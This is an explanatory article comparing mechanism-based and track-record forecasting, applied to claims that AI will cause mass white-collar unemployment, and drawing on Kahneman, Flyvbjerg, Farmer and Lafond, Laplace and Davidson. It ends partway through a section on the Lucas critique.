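# Mechanism and track record as guides to claims about AI's benefits and risks

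## What mechanism-based and track-record forecasts are

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on one of two kinds of evidence. Some forecasters explain what would cause an outcome. Others look at how similar cases turned out, or at where a measured trend is heading. People use both to support promises, such as faster economic growth or cures for disease, and warnings, such as mass unemployment. The two kinds of evidence often support opposite conclusions on the same question.

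In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the warning and the steps that Amodei and others expected. AI companies would keep improving their language models until the models matched or beat people at more and more tasks. Managers would notice how much they could save. They would stop creating new positions and refilling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out work on their own.

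Someone who judges the warning by its mechanism examines these steps by asking whether the models can do whole jobs or only parts of them, whether a firm still saves money after paying people to check the output, and whether lower prices raise demand so much that firms need more staff after all. This extra demand is an offsetting effect, which is a causal effect that works against the one in the forecast.

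Someone who judges Amodei's forecast by the record starts with earlier cases. Atkinson (2025), in *No, AI Robots Won’t Take All Our Jobs*, answered Amodei within about a week by pointing out that people had lived through technological disruptions before and had adapted. Atkinson also recalled a 2013 paper by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk from new technology. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI at Meta, made a similar argument in a reply that appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*. LeCun wrote that technological progress has always displaced some professions but "has never caused long-term mass unemployment". The period Amodei's forecast covers runs until May 2030, but in July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics saw no significant effect on the US labor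 market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*.

To make a mechanism-based forecast, a forecaster works out, step by step, what would cause the outcome. To make a track-record forecast, a forecaster reasons from past outcomes in comparable cases or from a measured trend.

### Three kinds of track record

The phrase "track record" covers three things that can conflict. One is the outcomes in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. LeCun uses earlier technological revolutions as his reference class and puts the base rate of lasting mass unemployment at zero.

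A measured trend follows the same quantity over time, so it needs no comparison with other cases. Trend extrapolation assumes that the past pattern will hold. Amodei relies on this for part of the argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that exponential progress in AI "now has a decade-long track record supporting it", and that if it continues, AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei's warning therefore draws on the history of AI systems, while LeCun's reply draws on the history of labor markets, and both records could be accurate.

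A forecaster's record is how often a person's or organization's earlier dated forecasts came true. Frey and Osborne's estimate belongs to a reference class of past warnings about automation, not to Amodei's record, because Amodei did not make it. A forecaster's motive is not part of the record either. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, describes an Axios interview in which LeCun said, "Don't listen to CEOs," arguing that they have a vested interest in making their products look powerful. That interest is a reason to check what chief executives predict, but it doesn't show how often they have been right.

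### The inside view and the outside view

The contrast between the two approaches has a well-known origin in psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. The answers centered on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

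Kahneman then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average in skills and resources. Minutes earlier, he had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, without connecting it to what he knew about the other teams. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

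In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, usually cited as 1979), Kahneman and Tversky draw the distinction in general terms, between singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, and distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. In forecasting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky call forecasting from the constituents of the problem the "internal approach" and forecasting from the results of similar cases the "external approach". In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo call the internal approach the "inside view" and blame it for overly optimistic forecasts because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

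Attention to detail can make a forecast worse, and Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is partly arithmetical. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss every one. The history of similar buildings already includes their combined effect, even for mishaps that nobody thought to list.

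Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in the curriculum story a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside-view forecast is far off. Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems have little or no relevant history. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia, which are more like questions about AI than like predicting when a textbook will be finished.

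The team's two-year estimate was partly an extrapolation from the time its existing chapters had taken. Kahneman describes this as a mistake, because the early chapters were easier and enthusiasm was at its peak. The record of other teams was a better guide than the team's own short record.

### What "outside view" has come to mean

Cases like this one make the two labels hard to apply, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in June 2021 that people should stop using them. In Kokotajlo's experience, "outside view" had come to cover reference classes, trend extrapolation, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. People used "inside view" just as broadly, for anything from detailed causal models to intuition. They had even used both terms for the same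 well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive.

Kokotajlo did not object to most of these methods in themselves, but to the way evidence for one lends unearned authority to the rest. Experiments support the use of reference classes in certain settings, but a person can also use "the outside view" to mean a feeling that a prediction is too strange to be true, which makes the feeling seem to have experimental support that it lacks. Kokotajlo proposed naming the method actually in use, so that others can ask which reference class was chosen and why.

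The experiments also dealt with cases that closely resembled one another. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, cites a study of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. The entry also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the invention of the internet is not as similar to the invention of agriculture as one student essay is to another. Someone else could just as well compare the internet with television, and nobody can tell from the past cases alone who has chosen the right class. Yudkowsky calls such exchanges "reference class tennis".

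Precise naming also avoids confusion over the terms "inside view" and "outside view". According to EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, some people use them for a different contrast, between reasoning alone and taking account of other people's disagreement. Someone who takes "the outside view" of Amodei's warning might therefore be judging it by the history of automation, or might mean only that most economists doubt it.

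### Capability, adoption and effect

Most claims about what AI will do to society have three linked parts: what the systems can do (capability), how widely people and firms use them (adoption), and what follows for society (effect). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, similarly explains that job forecasts diverge sharply because they depend on how fast AI advances, how quickly it spreads through the economy, how far it can substitute for labor, and how well firms and workers adapt.

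The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the links before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 90% to the necessary capability, 60% to rapid adoption if the capability arrives, and 40% to mass job loss if both happen. The chain then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. Even certainty about the capability would raise that figure only to 24%, because the other two links would still be uncertain.

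The evidence also differs from link to link. Researchers test AI systems often and on similar tasks, so a forecaster can extend the trend in capability, though a test score may not translate into an ability to do a job. For adoption, a forecaster can use earlier technologies as a reference class, since we know how long they took to spread through the economy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay that restates the jobs warning, Amodei treats adoption separately. He concedes that some firms will take years to adopt AI, and so gives a range of one to five years even though the capability may come sooner. But he expects faster adoption than critics do, based partly on the record and partly on a mechanism. He says businesses are taking up AI faster than any earlier technology, and that if established firms are slow, startups will help them or displace them.

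The two approaches conflict on the effect link. Amodei accepts the usual history. Farm machines first made farmers more productive, and even when machines did 90% of the work, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Later the machines did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and workers moved to factories and offices. He bets "pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons. AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did. It covers such a wide range of mental work that it will also be good at the new jobs and at the similar jobs displaced workers would turn to. It is progressing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may displace people of lower intellectual ability, who cannot simply retrain. And its makers find and close the gaps that would otherwise leave work for people. According to Angelo, LeCun replies that there is "nothing qualitatively different"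 about this revolution.

More history of the same kind will not settle that disagreement, because in every case in LeCun's class, machines left a large range of human abilities untouched. The base rate may not carry over to a technology that covers nearly all of those abilities if workers recovered by relying on them, but it may if they recovered because demand keeps growing. Choosing between these explanations requires a causal argument, but that argument does not establish how large the offsetting effect is. In May 2026 Amodei stressed that automating 90% of a job can make people far more productive in the rest, and in June he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, as Lichtenberg recounts. The same mechanism allows either result, depending on which force is larger.

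### How to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a measurable outcome and, for an uncertain event, a probability. Amodei's warning gives a range of dates, but its wording has varied. Axios first wrote that AI "could wipe out" half the jobs. In the essay, Amodei both recalls predicting that AI "could displace" half of them and writes that AI "will disrupt" half. A job that changes a great deal but survives would count as disrupted but not wiped out. The word "could" is also consistent with a probability of either 5% or 80%.

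For yes-or-no events with stated probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

- Forecast of 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast of 80%, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's score is the average squared error over many forecasts. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 100% or hedges to 60% can expect 0.20. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since an event correctly given an 80% chance still fails to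 happen one time in five.

Forecasts of quantities, such as the growth of several hundred occupations, need another measure. R squared is the share of the variation in actual outcomes that the forecasts account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the simplest case it is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a modest correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a correlation of 0.40, which gives an R squared of 0.16. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is then only 8% narrower than the range for its whole class.

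R squared in this form can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency predicts growth of 10%, 20% and 30% for three occupations, and they grow by 0%, 10% and 20%. The agency ranked the occupations correctly, and the correlation is perfect, so R squared is 1. But every prediction was ten percentage points too high, so the agency overestimated the level of employment.

A forecast's score needs to be compared with the score of a naive model, which is a simple rule such as "no change", "the line continues" or "the base rate applies". A more elaborate forecast should beat it. This comparison matters most for rare events. If a certain kind of disaster strikes in 5% of years, always answering "5%" gives an expected Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires knowing only the base rate. An expert with a detailed causal model who scores 0.06 has done worse,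 even though 0.06 is far better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

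## The case for judging by past cases and trends

Naive models are often hard to beat. People who judge claims by the record say this is because past outcomes already reflect the obstacles that a causal story leaves out. Kahneman and Lovallo made this argument about executives' plans, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg made it about railways and roads.

Causal stories can also persuade people more than they should, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this danger is greatest on subjects where nobody has much experience. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting methods, quotes Hanson's complaint that it is "way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and theories. Hanson would first test them on familiar subjects, where people can check whether they work, and apply only those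 that pass to the distant future.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting and scoring political experts' predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported no field in which the experts clearly outperformed crude extrapolation. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea. According to Muehlhauser, foxes tended to combine several outside views. Their success counts against relying on a single mechanism, though they use causal ideas too.

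### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) starts with the poor record of ordinary forecasts. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than planned, after inflation, and carried about half the passengers predicted. Road traffic forecasts were much closer on average, but half of them were off by more than 20% in either direction. Cost forecasts had not improved in the 70 years of available data.

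Flyvbjerg proposes two causes for this. One is optimism bias, an honest mistake in which planners expect things to go better than experience warrants. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. Cities that compete for national rail grants have a reason to do this, because a city that submits realistic figures may lose to one that doesn't. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and crude models cannot be the main cause, because some projects would then come in over budget and others under it, with an average error near zero, and the errors would have shrunk as the data and models improved.

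An overrun alone does not show whether the planner made an honest mistake or misled on purpose, and the two problems need different remedies. Honest planners will welcome a better forecasting method, but those who mislead on purpose have no use for one. Flyvbjerg therefore also recommends independent review and penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts.

The method itself has three steps:

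1. Choose a reference class of completed projects. It must be large enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 projects.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes. Of the road projects, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% overran by no more than 32%.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. Planners who estimate £100 million for a motorway, and who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget, should set aside £132 million. If they will accept a 50% risk, £115 million is enough.

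The table gives Flyvbjerg's figures for three kinds of project. The last two columns show how much planners should add to their estimate.

| Project type | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Addition for a 50% risk of overrun | Addition for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

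The first practical use came in October 2004, soon after the British government adopted these adjustments, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. Using the rail figures, Arup calculated that the budget would need to be £357 million for an even chance of covering the cost and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these amounts were probably too low, because the plan was at an earlier stage than the adjustments were meant for.

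The base cost was the only fact about Edinburgh that Arup's calculation used. Flyvbjerg allows planners to add less to the base cost only if they can show that they estimate costs better than the people who planned the earlier projects. Careful planning is not enough, since most of those people presumably thought they had planned carefully too.

Flyvbjerg's data show that ordinary forecasts were biased. They do not show how much better reference-class forecasts are, because none of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed used that method. Flyvbjerg relies on experiments for that comparison. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's average rating was 20% lower. The rating was still too high, but reminding students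 of something they already knew had been enough to lower it.

Transport also suits the method unusually well because planners can consult many finished projects of the same type. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology.

### Adjusting the base rate

Careful users of this approach start with the base rate and adjust it for what they know about the case. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose that 10% of claims of some kind have come true, and that a new claim of this kind has causal evidence, such as a successful small trial, that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability that the claim is true then rises from 10% to about 31%.

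Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. If the evidence accompanies 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it accompanies 80 true claims and 180 false ones. A claim with this evidence therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being true, or about 31%. The calculation is quicker with odds. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 9, and the evidence is four times as common among true claims as among false ones, so the odds become 4 to 9, which is the same 31%.

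So good evidence can triple the probability of a claim and still leave it more likely false than true. To judge the evidence, a forecaster has to ask how often false claims come with evidence of the same kind, which is why Hanson's complaint matters. If 90% of true claims come with a convincing causal story, but so do 80% of false ones, having a story raises the probability only from 10% to 11%. A second piece of evidence as strong as the trial would raise it from 31% to 64%, but only if it were independent of the first. A second expert who repeats the first expert's argument, for example, adds very little.

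Muehlhauser recommends starting from several reference classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and only then adjusting for causal knowledge. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. Suppose that just before dinner the visitor eats a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The visitor should then expect to enjoy the meal less, however good the reviews are. A large adjustment makes sense because people understand the mechanism well and it played no part in the past cases.

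### How well technology trends have held

Trends are a different kind of record, and researchers have tested them on a much larger scale. The best known is Moore's law, named after the Intel executive Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Its general form holds that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for airplanes, holds that the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

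Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the existing data well but predicted new data so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model has enough adjustable parts to match random variation in past data.

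The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose total production x grows over time t as e^(gt) and cost falls with production as x^(−w), where g and w are constants. Cost then falls over time as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that when one law made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

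The laws nevertheless imply different policies. If Wright's law describes the cause, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by paying for more of it, but this won't work if only time matters. Critics want a causal argument behind any trend partly because a good forecasting record does not settle which explanation is true.

A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

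yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper), and nₜ is that year's random shock. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so after an unexpectedly expensive year, costs continue to fall from the higher level rather than returning to the old trend line. To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the average past yearly change to the latest value of y.

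The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster's estimate of the drift is slightly off, so the error from that estimate grows with every year. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The τ comes from the new shocks and the τ²/m from the uncertain drift. The fraction in front allows for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate the variance too. Taking the square root gives a typical error, in multiples of a typical yearly shock:

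| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

Whether an error of this size matters depends on the strength of the trend. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 for transistors and a typical shock of 0.24. In a ten-year forecast from 20 past changes, the cost falls to about 1/148 of its starting level, with a typical error of a factor of 2.7. This forecast is useful because the expected fall is much larger than the typical error. For primary aluminum, with a drift of −0.02 and a typical shock of 0.08, the forecast is an 18% fall. The typical error is a factor of about 1.4, so the price could easily rise. Farmer and Lafond also found that one year's shock often carries over into the next, which tends to make real errors somewhat larger than these. When they extended the formula to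 allow for this, it matched the errors of their hindcasts well.

A forecaster can use this method to attach a probability to a trend without knowing what causes it. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts with detailed knowledge have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond cite several decades of forecasts that underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

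However, these results apply only to technologies that are already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Their findings therefore don't help predict which new technologies will start getting cheaper.

Using the underlying science to predict which technologies will succeed also seems difficult. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had forecast breakthrough technologies poorly, and suggested watching for products whose measured performance is already improving fast.

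Even a well-established trend can break. For decades, chips got faster at carrying out a single sequence of instructions. Muehlhauser writes that this trend broke down in 2004 because engineers could not reduce the energy per operation as quickly as they raised the speed, and the chips ran too hot. The physical argument was available beforehand, but it did not lead to good forecasts even within the industry. A researcher who looked into this for Muehlhauser reported that the industry's technical roadmaps contained advance warnings of the problem. The 2001 to 2005 editions still included speed figures that proved far too high, though these were labeled as targets. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include several breaks of this kind, but they judge such breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

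### American job creation and the fate of horses

These tests concern the unit cost of technologies, for which researchers have thousands of yearly figures, but claims about employment rest on a few large episodes. David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, relied on those episodes in 2026 to argue against predictions of mass unemployment. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his view that technology had been destroying and creating jobs for decades and that "It's no different this time". *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an op-ed in which Solomon traced the pattern from electrification in the 1900s to the digital revolution of the 1990s and wrote that the United States has "a long track record of creating new jobs in response ...".

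Solomon also pointed out that US civilian employment has grown by 145% since 1962, but the population grew too, which weakens this evidence. The bank's economists have better figures. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, reports their estimate that only 40% of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. They expect AI to raise productivity by 15% and, based on the historical relationship between such gains and job losses, forecast that 6–7% of jobs would disappear during the transition. Unemployment would rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or one million people.

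Forecasts made with one method can still vary in size with the details. In June, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated on the bank's podcast episode *How will AI impact the labor market* that the same 15% gain in productivity would displace about 9% of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He still expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year and new jobs to eventually absorb the displaced workers.

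The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, had rejected this kind of reasoning more than 40 years earlier. He compared humans with horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Leontief wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would diminish, as the role of horses had before tractors eliminated it. He is often quoted as writing that humans could go the way of horses, but Edwards notes that this is a later shortening.

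Leontief accepted the historical record and explained it. Steam and electricity replaced muscle, but somebody had to control the new machines, so demand for mental work rose and wages rose with it. Computers replace mental work. In principle, Leontief argued, a machine can replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Lower wages would only delay this, just as cutting horses' oat rations could only have delayed their replacement by tractors, because machines keep improving and wages cannot fall without limit. Growth in service jobs had offset some of the losses, but it would have to slow once services made up most of the economy.

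Past experience has so far been a better guide to unemployment than Leontief's forecast. In 1982, when US unemployment was above 10%, Leontief saw a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate later fell to 5.5% or lower in several periods. The post credits Leontief with foreseeing that some people would gain much more than others. It also expresses doubt that computers are more disruptive than what came before, since about 90% of American farm families had left farming in the 50 years before Leontief wrote. Leontief set no date for the decline of human labor, so nobody can yet judge that part of his forecast.

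The history of the horse shows how a good record can mislead. The number of horses in the United States peaked in about 1920. In 1915, someone judging by the record could have pointed out that the number of working horses had kept growing through decades of railways and steam engines. They could not have seen from the trend that the tractor was different. To see that, they needed to know that earlier machines had left work only horses could do, such as pulling a plow or hauling goods from the station, and that tractors and trucks could do that work.

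Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, replies that the comparison works only if AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. Goldman's economists attach a similar condition to their forecast. AEI's *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) quotes them as doubting that any rise in unemployment will be permanent "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some parts of production. If adoption is faster and AI also displaces more labor than past technologies did, they expect unemployment to rise by about 2.4 percentage points at the peak, or roughly four million people, but they still call that rise temporary if the condition holds.

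Solomon's claim that new occupations will appear is better supported than his claim that there will be enough of them, soon enough, for the people who need them. On the Goldman podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said that "no general law of economics" makes job creation match job destruction. Job creation exceeded job destruction in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly been lower since the late 1970s. Men without a college degree are now much less likely to have a job than they used to be.

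Solomon has made some concessions too. In a June interview, *The AI Productivity Boom with David Solomon* (2026), he predicted "reasonably full employment" in ten years but said the speed of change could make this disruption worse. He said he was "very unsure" how everything would play out, though many people were very sure.

### Which past cases count

Acemoglu and Briggs look at the same 80 years of American history and draw different lessons, partly because Acemoglu gives more weight to the decades since 1980. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class a forecaster chooses. A railway tunnel, for example, could count as rail or as a tunnel. By Flyvbjerg's figures, a planner with an estimate of £100 million needs a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it if the project counts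 as rail, and £123 million if it counts as a tunnel. For an 80% chance, the budgets are £157 million and £155 million, so the choice hardly matters to a cautious planner.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that interpretations of probability other than frequentism have their own versions of this problem, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens. If Hájek is right, people who give up base rates and trust their own judgment of a case still face the problem, because they have to decide which features of the case matter.

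*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. These methods should therefore help more with forecasts about several hundred occupations than with the question of whether AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, which is a single case.

Forecasters disagree about how to judge single cases with few precedents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, accepts that the outside view works better when problems are causally similar and people tend to be too optimistic about them. He thinks it fails on something new and leads only to "reference class tennis". He would instead picture the causal process and draw only rough conclusions, and only when the considerations heavily favor one side. He also objects that forecasts from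 a single favored reference class tend to be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies.

Hanson draws the opposite lesson from novelty. People are least able to tell a good new theory from a bad one when they know little about the subject, so Hanson would rely on categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems. This approach does not assume that there is one correct category, and it rules out categories invented to win an argument.

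Combining several reference classes, as Muehlhauser proposes, answers the worry about false precision, because the spread between their predictions shows how uncertain the forecast is. But Muehlhauser also says that a reference class works best when its members have a causal structure similar to the new case, and a forecaster cannot judge that without some idea of what caused the past outcomes. So in practice nobody can judge by the record alone. The defensible version of the position is that forecasters should use causal knowledge to choose the cases and adjust the result, but not as a substitute for the record.

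### Events that have never happened

LeCun may be right that technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment, but it would be rash to conclude from this base rate of zero that the probability is also zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem: how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the chance was the same every day and that, before any sunrises were observed, every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. These assumptions give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), a formula known as the rule of succession.

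The probability that the run will end on the next occasion is therefore 1/(N + 2). If someone counts four past waves of automation, none of which led to lasting mass unemployment, the rule gives a probability of 1/6 that the fifth will, so a perfect record this short is only weak reassurance.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year. The probability of no success in 16 further years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,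 or about 80%, which leaves roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson then rejected this result. With N equal to zero, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, so somebody using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Starting that high makes every later estimate too high. Davidson instead chose the first-year probability by looking at other ambitious technologies that researchers had seriously tried to build, and at technologies that had transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

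In the simplest version of this model, a first-year probability of 1/X becomes 1/(X + N) after N years of failure. After 64 years of failure, researchers' chance of succeeding in the next 16 years is 16/(X + 79). An X of 2 gives Laplace's 20%. Davidson's preferred value of 300 gives 4%, while 100 gives 9% and 1,000 gives between 1% and 2%.

The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year is one attempt, 8% if attempts depend on the amount of research work, and 15% if they depend on the computing power that goes into AI. The last two figures are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly. After weighing these versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, Davidson reached about 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. Choosing what counts as an attempt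 is another form of the reference-class problem, and Davidson acknowledges that different people using the method would get different results.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, a guide to Davidson's report, describes the report's model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. One reader of the LessWrong version accepted part of the model as a reasonable simplification but called the model useless, objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson answers in the report that the trials need not be real. They are a convenient way to assign probabilities to the different amounts of total effort AGI might take, and a different mathematical form would give similar results because the inputs matter far more than the form.

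The model is more convincing as a check on people who take decades of failure as proof that AGI is very far away. Davidson found that the failures alone cannot justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. To go lower, a person would need to have believed in 1956, before any research had failed, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson also did not intend the 8% as a final forecast. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems had come to human abilities, and expected readers to revise the figure to account for it.

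## The case for requiring a causal mechanism

To revise Davidson's figure in light of recent AI systems, a reader needs some account of what makes those systems capable. Some people think that every forecast from past cases needs a causal account of this kind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A past pattern supports a forecast only if whatever produced the pattern will still be at work.
2. Only a causal account can show whether it will be.
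3. So someone who has the record but no mechanism cannot foresee a break in the pattern.

Few people would deny that a pattern depends on its causes, as the fate of the American horse illustrates. The claim that *only* a causal account can justify a forecast is more doubtful. When a trend has held for decades, people have some reason to expect it to hold next year even if nobody can explain it. Farmer and Lafond measured how reliable such forecasts are for more than 50 technologies. But their method estimates the usual size of an error, not the circumstances that would end a trend, which a forecaster needs to know when conditions are about to change.

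### How a policy can break the pattern behind it

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made this argument about the statistical models economists used to compare government policies. The models included a version of the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting permanently higher inflation.

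Lucas traced the pattern to firms' incomplete information. A firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for the product has grown or prices are rising everywhere. It assumes a bit of both and produces more. In simplified form:

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

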